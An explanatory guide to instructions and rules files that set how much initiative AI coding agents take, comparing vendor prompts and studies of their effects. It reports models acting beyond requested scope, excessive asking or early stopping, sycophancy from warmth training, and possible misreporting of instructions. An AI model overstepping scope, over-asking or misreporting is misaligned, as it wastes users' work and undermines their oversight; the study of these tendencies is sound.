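Training a model to be warm carries a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for rewriting responses in a warmer tone required every factual detail to stay the same, so errors deliberately added to the examples are unlikely to explain the loss of reliability. Turning up ChatGPT's warmth doesn't retrain the model, so that setting could have a much smaller effect.

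But OpenAI does train its models to perform the personalities, and this training can affect people who never selected them. While training the Nerdy personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Nerdy produced 66.7% of mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses, but during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. These mentions were harmless, and OpenAI doesn't report that flattery or inaccuracy spread in the same way.

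Personal details in the instructions can affect accuracy too. Wang and colleagues gave two models 514 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and repeated the test for 10 simulated users. Some had a short profile, such as that of a mayor or a retired person with eight grandchildren, and others had a random chat history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with the simulated users than in any run without them. The drop was modest and the models are old by now, but the result is still a reason to leave out biographical details that don't bear on the work.

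The researchers also had 800 people ask questions through their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the bare models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's accounts. The difference can't be attributed to custom instructions alone, because the accounts also had memories and the products' own system prompts.

Customizing an assistant may change the user's behavior as well. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed.

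Clarifying questions can have a similar effect. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that asked clarifying questions with one that didn't, in an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions. Some of the assistant's answers were designed to break a constraint the user had stated. Participants who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. A tenant who has just told ChatGPT that the repair matters most should still check that the shortened email asks for it.

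## Instructions that set when to act, ask or stop

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish sample instructions for developers that control how much initiative an assistant takes, and users can paste most of them into custom instructions or a rules file. The vendors wrote many of these samples to correct the tendencies of particular models and rarely give test results, so the samples are a starting point for users to test on their own work.

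### Anthropic's paired instructions

Anthropic's general prompting guide contains two short blocks for system prompts. A developer can add `default_to_action` to make Claude more likely to act, or `do_not_act_before_instructions` to make it more hesitant.

| Situation | `default_to_action` | `do_not_act_before_instructions` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Make changes instead of only suggesting them | Leave files alone unless the user clearly asks for a change |
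| Unclear intent | Infer the most useful likely action and go ahead | Give information, do research and make recommendations |
| Missing details | Find them with tools instead of guessing | Not covered |
| What justifies an edit | The model's judgment that the user wants one | An explicit request from the user |

Neither block instructs the model to ask questions. When a request is ambiguous, the model makes an informed guess and acts on it under one block, and provides information under the other. The choice between them therefore mostly determines whether the model treats a request as permission to make changes. A user who wants the model to point out ambiguities has to add an instruction for that.

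A user who asks "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" sometimes gets only suggestions when they wanted edits. With `default_to_action`, the model leans toward making the edits, although the instruction's last clause leaves room for it to decide that the user wanted only suggestions. With `do_not_act_before_instructions`, it leans toward giving suggestions, since "suggest" is not an explicit request to change anything.

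A user who has this problem only occasionally can skip both blocks and write "Change this function to improve its performance", which Anthropic gives as the more effective wording. Unlike rephrasing a single request, adding a block also affects every later request, including those from someone reviewing a colleague's code who only wants ideas.

For the login test, `default_to_action` favors an edit. The model is also instructed to look up missing details, such as whether somebody renamed the field on purpose. The project's version history might settle this with a note such as "Use email on all forms". If the history doesn't help, the wording still favors going ahead. Under `do_not_act_before_instructions`, the programmer gets the explanation, perhaps with a proposed fix, because the block allows recommendations. A programmer with a release due in an hour then has to send a second message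 to get the test repaired.

The pair also doesn't cover how far an edit should extend, so under `default_to_action` the agent might repair one test or all three. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has separate wording for this. If the model finds an existing bug or anything else the task doesn't mention, it should leave it alone and report it at the end, unless the requested behavior can't work without changing it. If the task is ambiguous, the model should follow the reading that the wording and the surrounding code most directly support, and state that assumption. With this wording, the agent would repair the login test and mention the other two.

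Anthropic reports that the scope wording substantially reduced unrequested additions and extra test files, with no measurable change in task success, but it gives no figures. Qu and colleagues' experiment offers some independent support for stating limits explicitly. However, its consent statements concerned particular tasks, while Anthropic's wording has to work for tasks its writer has never seen.

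Anthropic offers another block of instructions, written for Opus 4.6, about when to seek approval. It encourages local, reversible actions such as editing files and running tests. The model should ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as deleting a branch or commenting on an issue.

### The Proactive and Learning styles

Claude Code's Proactive output style has much the same effect as `default_to_action`. It makes Claude start work at once and make assumptions about routine details. According to Anthropic, Claude also doesn't switch to plan mode, where it proposes changes before editing, unless the user asks for a plan. The user can redirect Claude at any point.

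Under this style, the assistant is meant to check with the user in the conversation before deleting data or changing a shared or production system. Permission prompts are separate and stay the same. In Manual mode, a user could therefore get a question about deleting a database table and then a prompt to approve the command. In a more permissive mode, this advisory check might be the only warning.

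The Learning style leaves some decisions to the user. Suppose a programmer asks for a limit on failed login attempts. Claude writes the routine code until it reaches a design decision, such as whether to lock the account or only slow down further attempts. It then adds a `TODO(human)` comment where the programmer should write a few lines, explains what it has built so far and what to consider, and stops. Once the programmer has written the lines, Claude comments on them and continues. In the Proactive style, Claude would probably make the choice itself if it considered it routine.

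In the Learning style, Claude still handles routine implementation without consulting the user, so the style isn't cautious in general. When Claude leaves a decision to the user, it has them write code. This suits someone who is learning to program or wants to stay in practice. Someone who only wants a say in design decisions, as Milco did, is probably better off instructing Claude to ask about them.

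### Acting first and asking last

According to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, GPT-6 Astra tends to ask questions where earlier models would have made assumptions. For developers who want the model to work more autonomously, OpenAI offers a prompt that tells it to infer the scope of a task and keep going until it reaches the user's goal. The prompt allows the model to resolve conflicts between versions of the code or draft a set of changes for others to review, but not to take steps that are clearly destructive or irreversible.

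The prompt that tells the assistant to treat "can you..." as an instruction to do the work also applies this rule to "I want to..." and "help me...". The assistant then can't just answer "Yes", propose a plan or offer to continue.

This doesn't fully settle the login-test request. If "Can you look at why the login test fails?" becomes "Look at why the login test fails", an explanation satisfies the request. But the same prompt rules out partial solutions, so a model that treats the task as fixing the test will edit the file. A developer who wants only a diagnosis should say so. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 has suitable wording, which tells the model to report its findings and stop when a user describes a problem, asks a question or thinks out loud.

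OpenAI also advises that the model complete the work the user has already authorized before asking anything, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". If the task is to publish a website, the agent prepares the whole site and leaves approval as the final step. This works well for approvals because people can judge a finished page more easily than a proposal for one, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer before it starts building.

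OpenAI's prompt handles clarifying questions in the same way, but the approach suits them less well. If the rename was a slip, the repaired login test is the wrong fix, and the programmer may approve it because it looks complete. Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1 fits this case better. When a question comes up partway through, the model first does everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It then states the assumption it made, or asks the user instead when a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. On the login test, the agent could trace the failure, find the two related tests and search the version history before raising the rename.

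GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar habit to its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's suggested prompt limits the reasons for stopping to clarify:

- a significant change in the scope of the task
- a concrete obstacle
- a decision that the user needs to make
- an irreversible or destructive action

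OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This removes much of the delay that makes questions annoying, but the developer has to build the tool into the application.

Anthropic has seen the same early stopping in Fable 5.1, which sometimes asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user has already requested. The instructions it offers as a remedy begin with the sentences Milco found in Claude Code about a user who isn't watching. Anthropic says this opening produces much of the effect and advises developers to keep it as written. It also warns that the instructions can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, which fits what Milco described.

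The Fable 5.1 version of this text makes an exception for questions and descriptions of problems, so the agent should respond to the login-test request with an explanation and no edit. The exception wouldn't apply if a programmer wrote "Fix the login test", because that is a request for a change. The agent would then have good reason to choose an interpretation of the rename and proceed.

### Decision rules and absolute rules

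Most of these samples set conditions for acting or asking, such as whether a step is reversible. The agent would ask about a misspelled comment as well as the renamed field under a safer-looking instruction such as "ALWAYS ask before editing a test". "NEVER ask me questions" prevents both the trivial questions and the useful one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide recommends keeping words like ALWAYS and NEVER for true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgment calls, including when to search and when to ask for clarification, it recommends decision rules, which name the condition that should settle the matter. For failing tests, a programmer could write:

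> If a test fails because the code changed, check whether the change was deliberate. If you can't tell, ask me. Otherwise fix the test and tell me what you assumed.

Under this rule, the assistant asks about the rename if the version history doesn't explain it, but not about the misspelled comment. An absolute rule treats both cases the same because it leaves out the reason for asking. The better a model follows instructions, the more often it will apply an absolute rule where the user would have wanted an exception.

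OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same condition for when a model should ask. Under a sample instruction in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide, the model asks only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, and it keeps the question narrow. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model checks in only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work.

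Both conditions depend on the model noticing the ambiguity. An agent that never considers that the rename might be a slip won't ask about it. Absolute rules avoid this weakness if they concern easily recognized events, so they suit actions such as publishing or deleting, where a mistaken exception could also be harmful. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* suggests asking whether one would give the instruction to a strong new hire on day one. That test supports "Never publish without my approval" but not an order to reread the style guide before every paragraph.

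Heavy emphasis can make a model apply a sound rule too often. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models, so "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may make them overuse the tool. It recommends "Use this tool when..." instead.

Anthropic says that explaining the reason for an instruction is often more useful than emphasizing the instruction, because Claude can generalize from the reason. *Notes on collaborating with Claude Opus* (2026), one user's observations, reports that Claude visibly took account of an instruction more often, and carried it out better, when the reason was included. Suppose a programmer writes, "Ask before you change a test to match new code, because our tests have caught accidental renames before." The agent then has grounds to ask about an error message that changed unexpectedly, even though the instruction doesn't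 mention error messages.

The same applies to single requests. Anthropic says that Fable 5 tends to perform better when it knows what the user is working on and what the result is for. If the programmer writes, "Can you look at why the login test fails? We release in an hour and every test has to pass", they almost certainly want the assistant to fix that test and the other two. The programmer doesn't need a standing instruction, which would also apply tomorrow, when there is no release.

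### How the defaults have changed

The effect of an instruction depends on the model's default behavior, which vendors keep changing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* covers a model from late 2025 that could end long tasks before finishing them. Its sample prompt tells the model to be "extremely biased for action" and to go ahead when a directive is somewhat ambiguous. If a user asks "should we do x?" and the model thinks the answer is yes, the prompt tells it to also do x. The model would therefore rename a field if it agreed with the change, even if the user only wanted an opinion.

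For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers to state explicitly when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. It then described GPT-5.6 as proactive, but for GPT-6 Astra it again supplied text that encourages action.

Claude's defaults have also shifted between literal and proactive. In a 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that customers who liked earlier models going "above and beyond" might have to ask for it. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 then tended to build more than the user wanted. Anthropic listed better instruction following as a highlight of Opus 4.7 and literal instruction following as one of the main things to know about Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 and Opus 5, both released later, sometimes do more than the user asked.

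The table gives the tendencies that the vendors describe and the corrections they suggest.

| Model | Tendency | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 models (2025 guide) | Less likely than earlier models to exceed the request | Ask for extra work explicitly |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Add unrequested files and abstractions | Make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary |
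| Claude Sonnet 5 | Takes instructions literally | State how widely an instruction applies |
| Claude Fable 5 | Occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email | Answer a question with an assessment and stop |
| Claude Opus 5 | Can add steps or reinterpret the task | Deliver what the user asked for, at the intended scope |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Asks permission for requested steps, but sometimes fixes nearby code | Use separate instructions on finishing the task and on scope |
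| GPT-5.1 | May stop before finishing | Favor action, even on ambiguous directives |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks where earlier models would have assumed | Treat "can you..." as an instruction to act |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May propose a step and wait | Stop only for a few stated reasons |

Fable 5.1 can ask too many questions about the main task while also taking on work outside it, which shows that "more proactive" or "less proactive" is too crude a description. An instruction that simply encourages initiative could lead it to take on even more work outside the task.

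Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" as one of the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and approvals as one of the differences between Fable 5.2 and earlier models. Instructions on these points are especially worth rechecking when switching to either model.

### When an old correction overshoots

Suppose a developer found an agent too hesitant and added an instruction to favor action, after which the agent stopped at about the right points. If the next model acts more readily by default, the same instruction makes it continue past those points. This can also happen if the default is unchanged but the new model follows the instruction more strictly.

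According to Anthropic, when Sonnet 5 is told to report only serious bugs in a code review, it may investigate as thoroughly as an earlier model but report fewer bugs, because it follows the instruction more strictly. A team could wrongly conclude that the model is weaker. Opus 5 now checks its own work by default, so an old instruction to add a verification step makes it check too much. Anthropic says that removing such instructions reduces waste without lowering quality.

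Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the old text had become unnecessary for writing code, but weaker evidence about initiative, since an agent can score well on coding tasks and still ask too few questions.

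Product Compass reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Its writer had Fable 5 read the 166 instruction files their agents follow, and the model flagged guardrails meant for weaker models, such as restating the plan before acting. The writer deleted them and reports better results, but that is one person's impression. A model's assessment of which instructions it needs also deserves some skepticism, especially if those instructions limit what it may do.

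Old instructions can also make a model too hesitant. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skills and files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear or conflicting guidance can make it pause early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files. It also suggests prompting the model to name the skill file that made it pause and quote the relevant line. Models can misreport their instructions, but the user can check the quotation against the file.

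After a switch to a new model, it therefore makes sense to remove the old lines about initiative, try some typical requests, and restore only the lines that fix a problem that still occurs. Those requests should include a question that calls for an explanation, like the one about the login test, and a request with two plausible readings. Limits on destructive actions should stay throughout, since their purpose doesn't depend on a model's habits.

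### Reasoning effort

The effort setting also affects initiative, mainly by changing how much the model takes on. At low and medium effort, Sonnet 5 limits its work to what the user asked, and at low effort it is also more literal. At higher effort, Fable 5 can gather more context than a routine task needs, and Anthropic supplies an instruction to prevent unrequested tidying and refactoring at those levels. OpenAI says higher effort can help GPT-6.2 persist through the final checks on complex or long tasks.

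Lowering effort is still a poor way to stop unwanted extras, because it reduces the thinking the task requires. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5 may think too little about moderately complex tasks at low effort. An agent might then edit only the login test without looking into why the rename happened. A scope instruction at normal effort addresses the extras more directly.

A saved effort setting may also need rechecking after a model upgrade. Anthropic says the same level name doesn't mean the same amount of thinking in different models, and advises developers who tested the levels on Fable 5 to repeat the tests on Fable 5.1.

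## Project rules files in coding tools

A rules file keeps standing instructions alongside a project's code. It applies to everyone who opens the project with a compatible agent, unlike custom instructions, which apply to one person across projects. The file is usually a short document in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Teams can review changes to it as they would changes to the code.

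Each tool looks for particular file names. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists them for five tools, based on the tools' documentation. The list is from February 2026, so some entries may have changed.

| Tool | Main rules file | Other places for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md` | None listed |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.override.md` |
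| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | `.github/instructions/`; also reads `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` |
| Cursor | `AGENTS.md` | `.cursor/rules/` |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md` | None listed |

The tool loads the main file at the start of a session and adds its text to the model's input, so the agent has the rules before the user types anything. A file under the wrong name may never load. Claude Code did not read `AGENTS.md` when Galster and colleagues checked, and many teams got around this with a `CLAUDE.md` file that did little more than point to `AGENTS.md`. The researchers counted 301 of these files. A pointer makes sense for a team that uses several tools, since two full copies of the rules can become inconsistent.

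### How the files combine

Suppose the programmer with the broken login test has a personal file for all projects that says "Explain before you edit." The project's own file says how to run the tests, and a third file, in the `payments` folder, says "Ask before changing anything here." Tools generally add such files together. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that Codex also layers instructions from several levels.

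In Claude Code, the personal and project files load when the session starts, and the file in the subfolder loads when the agent reads something in that folder. While the agent works on the login test, it has only the first two. If it later opens the payment code, it then has all three. The loading order doesn't settle contradictions between the files.

Most path-specific rules concern technical conventions. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) gives an example in which one rule prescribes a styling library for the components directory and another prescribes a validation library for the API directory. Path-specific rules also suit instructions about how much latitude the agent has, since a wrong guess does more harm in some folders than in others. However, an agent may plan a change to the whole project before it opens the `payments` folder, and so plan without that folder's rule about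 asking. A team that wants the agent to ask early should put the rule in the main file.

### Facts and instructions about latitude

Rules files mix two kinds of text. Some lines describe the project, and others tell the agent how far it may go. This six-line file for the login project keeps them apart:

```
# Facts about the project
- `npm test -- login` runs the login tests. The full suite takes 20 minutes.
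- `src/forms/fields.ts` holds the agreed field names for every form.
# How far to go
- Do not refactor or repair code outside the requested change. Report it instead.
- If you can't tell whether a code change was deliberate, ask before editing its test.
```

The agent needs to ask about the rename only if `fields.ts` doesn't show whether it was deliberate. If the file lists "email", the agent has good evidence that it was and can update the test. If the file still lists "user", the rename looks like a slip.

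The first instruction about latitude limits what the agent may work on. If the instruction prohibited only refactoring, an agent could reasonably repair the sign-up and password-reset tests, because fixing a broken test isn't refactoring. The words "or repair" rule this out, and the agent should mention the two tests at the end. The second instruction covers asking the user, but requiring approval still takes a permission mode.

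The two kinds of text are also worth separating because they go out of date for different reasons. The first fact becomes false when the team speeds up its tests. The instruction about refactoring may become unnecessary or too strict when the team switches to a new model.

Some lines in a rules file affect how much freedom an agent has without mentioning it. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a change that added the rule "Write tests for every change" to a project's rules file. The rule reads like a quality standard, but it also widens every request, so an agent that follows it will write a new test even when the user asked only for a corrected label.

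### What developers write

Four studies have examined rules files in public projects. They sampled different tools and counted different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Jiang and Nam studied 401 open-source repositories with rules for Cursor, a code editor built around AI. (A repository is a project's folder of code together with its history.) They developed their categories by hand on 30 repositories, then had a Gemini model label the rest line by line, with substantial agreement between the model and the human coders. The lines fell into five themes:

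- **Guidelines**, such as advice on testing, appeared in 89% of repositories.
- **Project information**, such as what each folder contains, appeared in 85%.
- **Conventions**, such as naming rules, appeared in 84%.
- **Directives aimed at the model** appeared in 50%.
- **Examples** of good and bad practice also appeared in 50%, although the researchers left out code blocks, so the true share is higher.

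Directives aimed at the model made up only 8% of lines. They included personas, output formats, step-by-step workflows and a "behavior" category that covers caution, checking and asking. One project told the model to "Always ask clarifying questions" when it lacked context. Another told it not to run a specific cleanup command after the tests, even if they passed, because the developer wanted to run it personally or request it explicitly. A proactive agent might otherwise consider it helpful to run that command.

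Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 rules files from 1,925 repositories, covering Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They measured length and editing history for all of them, but classified the instructions, using 16 types, in a sample of only 332 files. Testing was the most common type, appearing in 75.9% of the sampled files, followed by implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). Security appeared in only 14.8%.

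Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, split the rules files of 83 projects into 7,310 separate rules. The projects used Cursor, Windsurf, Trae, Qoder or Kiro, and their developers reported building them with AI. Most projects were small, and about half had a single contributor. The two largest groups of rules concerned writing code (26.3%) and managing the development process (26.0%).

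None of the three content studies counts rules about scope, asking or autonomy separately. The nearest categories give a rough idea:

| Study | Nearest category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Nam | Model behavior, including asking and verifying | 36% of repositories, 2% of lines |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | "AI Integration", including the agent's role and links to other AI tools | 24.1% of sampled files |
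| Cai and colleagues | "AI Behavior & Decision Strategies" | 414 rules, or 5.66% |

These categories include many rules unrelated to latitude, such as telling the model to verify information before presenting it. They also miss some relevant rules, since a coder could easily have filed "Do not refactor outside the requested change" under workflow or code quality. The true share is therefore uncertain, but rules about initiative, such as when the agent should stop, are probably a small minority in a typical file, which contains much more about the project.

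Galster and colleagues searched 32,564 established open-source repositories to see which mechanisms projects use to configure AI coding tools, and found some configuration in 2,853. They distinguished eight mechanisms, including rules files, settings files, hooks and subagents. About 91% of the configured repositories had at least one rules file, and often nothing else. Apart from Cursor's separate rules and Gemini's settings files, no other mechanism appeared in as many as 20% of the repositories for any of the four main tools.

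A Claude Code project enforces limits through settings files and hooks, so most of these projects shared only advisory text. Individual developers may still have had strict permission rules on their own computers, which the researchers couldn't see.

### Stated priorities and written rules

Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 people who had configured such rules and asked them to rate 25 categories from 1 to 5. The ratings didn't match how often developers write each kind of rule. System architecture had the highest average, 4.25, but made up only 2.7% of rules. Workflow conventions were the most common category, at 9.3%, but their average rating was in the lowest quarter.

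Respondents considered rules about the AI's behavior and decisions fairly important, rating them 3.99 on average, slightly above code style at 3.94, even though there were few such rules. A low count doesn't necessarily mean neglect, since a project may need dozens of naming rules but only one sentence about refactoring. The survey reached a narrow group, and fewer than 5% of the 2,140 delivered invitations led to a usable response.

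The survey answers and the projects' histories differed most clearly on why rules change. In the survey, 78% of respondents said they modify rules to correct the AI's mistakes. The researchers also examined 1,540 changes in the projects' histories and found a clear reason for 504. Only 6% of those were corrections, while more than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information.

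The method probably explains some of this gap. A change counted as clear only if its commit message (the note saved with it) or the other files changed with it directly supported a reason. A rule that refers to a new folder easily meets this standard. But a developer who adds "stop creating extra files" after an annoying session may write only "update rules", and the study would have excluded that change. Rules about latitude are especially likely to be added this way, so counts based on the project histories may miss some of them.

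About 72% of respondents said they have an AI generate rules and then refine the result. This works better for facts about the project than for how much the assistant should do without being asked. A model can find the test command by reading the project, but the code doesn't show whether the team wants the model to repair related tests unprompted, so someone has to add that rule.

Rules files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had edited 67% of the Claude Code files in their collection more than once. A typical edit to one of these files added 57 words, while deletions were small for all three tools. Cai and colleagues found that deletions were relatively more common in rules about AI behavior, where they made up 35% of changes. Developers may have been removing corrections that newer models no longer needed, but Cai and colleagues don't give reasons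 for the changes in that category.

Outdated lines in a rules file can do harm. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex, in which an outdated instruction file contradicted the existing code. Where no other instruction corrected the file, the agents followed it in 90.1% of their choices. In the login project, a forgotten line saying that forms use the field name "user" could lead an agent to undo a deliberate rename.

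### Effects on correctness, cost and speed

Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments on rules files disappears when correctness, cost and speed are considered separately. Some experiments found higher costs, while others found faster work.

The largest experiment, reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each attempted two sets of Python tasks drawn from real projects. The first had 300 tasks from popular repositories without rules files, so the researchers had each agent generate one with its recommended command. The second had 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had already written such files. For this set, the researchers compared results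 with no file, a generated file and the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests.

According to the latest version of the paper, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, compared with having no file. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones.

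Generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second. For developers' files, the paper gives 19% as the maximum increase, but according to its cost figures, 19% is the average across the four combinations. The increase ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to about 42% for GPT-5.2, whose average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54. The GPT-5.2 figures varied widely between tasks, so the 42% is imprecise.

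Costs rose largely because the agents followed the files. They ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Overviews of the codebase, which vendors often recommend, didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini used steps looking for rules files that were already in its input. The researchers recommend limiting the file to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

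*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July 2026 with newer models. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects, with 288 evaluated runs. The agents had no rules, the full file in every request, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. With the full file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%, but these differences are too small to mean much.

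The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's review of the near misses is more informative. The agents had usually made a programming mistake, such as connecting a check incorrectly, that no fact about the project would have prevented.

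One project's file, which warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in five tasks from one project, and Codex showed no such change. Still, the warning could plausibly explain the savings, because without it an agent has to run the suite to learn how slow it is.

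Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. They gave Codex 124 tasks from 10 repositories, once with the project's `AGENTS.md` file and once without. All the tasks were small, based on past changes of at most 100 lines. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%. But output is a tiny fraction of what the model processes, and median total tokens rose by 1.3%. The researchers didn't score correctness. They inspected 50 tasks only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

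| Experiment | Correctness | Cost or tokens | Speed or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | No significant change | Cost up 20% and 23% | 2.5 and 3.9 more steps |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | No significant change | Cost up about 19% | 3.3 more steps |
| Khatri, full file | No detectable change | No clear change in output tokens | Faster in one project, with Claude Code only |
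| Lulla and colleagues | Not scored | Output tokens down 16.6%, total up 1.3% | Median time down 28.6% |

A rules file can thus make an agent faster without making it more accurate or reducing the number of tokens it processes. Extra input takes little time to process, but every token the model generates adds to the wait.

Some disagreement remains. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' files made GPT-5.2 use 20% more reasoning tokens, which normally count as output, while Lulla and colleagues found that such files reduced the output of a closely related model. The tasks may account for this, since Lulla and colleagues used only small changes. They also selected rules files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Khatri suggests that earlier results differ because each study tested a different company's agent, but this can't be the whole explanation, since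 Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude Code and Codex.

The evidence favors keeping a rules file to a short list of things that are hard to discover. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from instruction files with every combination of five types of content. Including all five types didn't reliably improve the code. Rebuilding a library from scratch is an unusual task, so this is only weak support for a short list. All these experiments used models that vendors have since replaced. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as more sensitive to such files, might respond more strongly to both good and bad ones.

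### Why passing tests say little about scope

None of these experiments measured whether the agent kept to the scope the user wanted. An agent that repairs the login test and then rewrites the form's layout can pass every test and count as a success, just like one that changes a single word. A rule against refactoring could therefore work perfectly without changing the success rate, so the lack of improvement in correctness is no reason to leave such a rule out.

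*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a bug that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and data conversions that nobody had requested. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports similar behavior in larger tasks that agents appeared to complete. Agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, and created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs that involved running or testing a system. Typical rates are lower, but an evaluation that checks only the final result would miss these extras.

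### Experiments that measure unrequested changes

No published experiment appears to have compared the number of unrequested changes with and without a scope rule in a rules file. The closest studies put scope limits in the request itself or supplied them separately for each task.

Zhu and colleagues introduced one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured how much more than this each model changed. To calculate the distance between a buggy function and a repaired version, they counted the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer version. A model's excess is the distance for its repair minus the distance for the smallest repair. For example, if a function has 100 tokens and needs one replaced, a model that replaces 20 without changing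 the length has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

The basic prompt asked the model to fix the function. A second version added the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every combination. It fell most where it had been highest. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, hardly changed. The share of repairs that passed the tests also rose, by 2.3 percentage points.

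This is good evidence that a short, general instruction can reduce unnecessary edits. The wording didn't depend on the particular bug, so it could go into a rules file unchanged. But the functions averaged about 10 lines, and the instruction was right next to the request. In a rules file, the same instruction might be surrounded by 500 other words and appear an hour before the request it applies to. Compliance also varies sharply from one rule to the next, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026).

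Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested limits on work that spans many files. They gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in a company's system of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. In one condition, the agent received only the request. In the other, it also received a "boundary contract", a list of which files the agent may edit, may only inspect, must include and must leave alone. A separate agent prepared each list from general knowledge about the system, without seeing the expected solution.

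With the lists, unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22 across the 40 tasks. Necessary edits that the agent missed also fell, from 62 to 34, and fully acceptable results rose from 9 to 18. The agent attempted each task only once per condition, so chance may have affected the exact numbers. The lists also helped the agent find the right files, which a general rule against refactoring wouldn't do.

The drop in omissions is useful to anyone writing a scope rule, because a rule that only prohibits things could discourage an agent from updating a test that its own change broke. The boundary contracts avoided this by naming required files as well as protected ones. A rules file can do something similar in general terms: "Change only what the request needs, including any tests your change breaks."

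The experiment by Qu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Removing a statement of consent led to more out-of-scope actions, with increases of 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points across the models they tested both with and without the statement.

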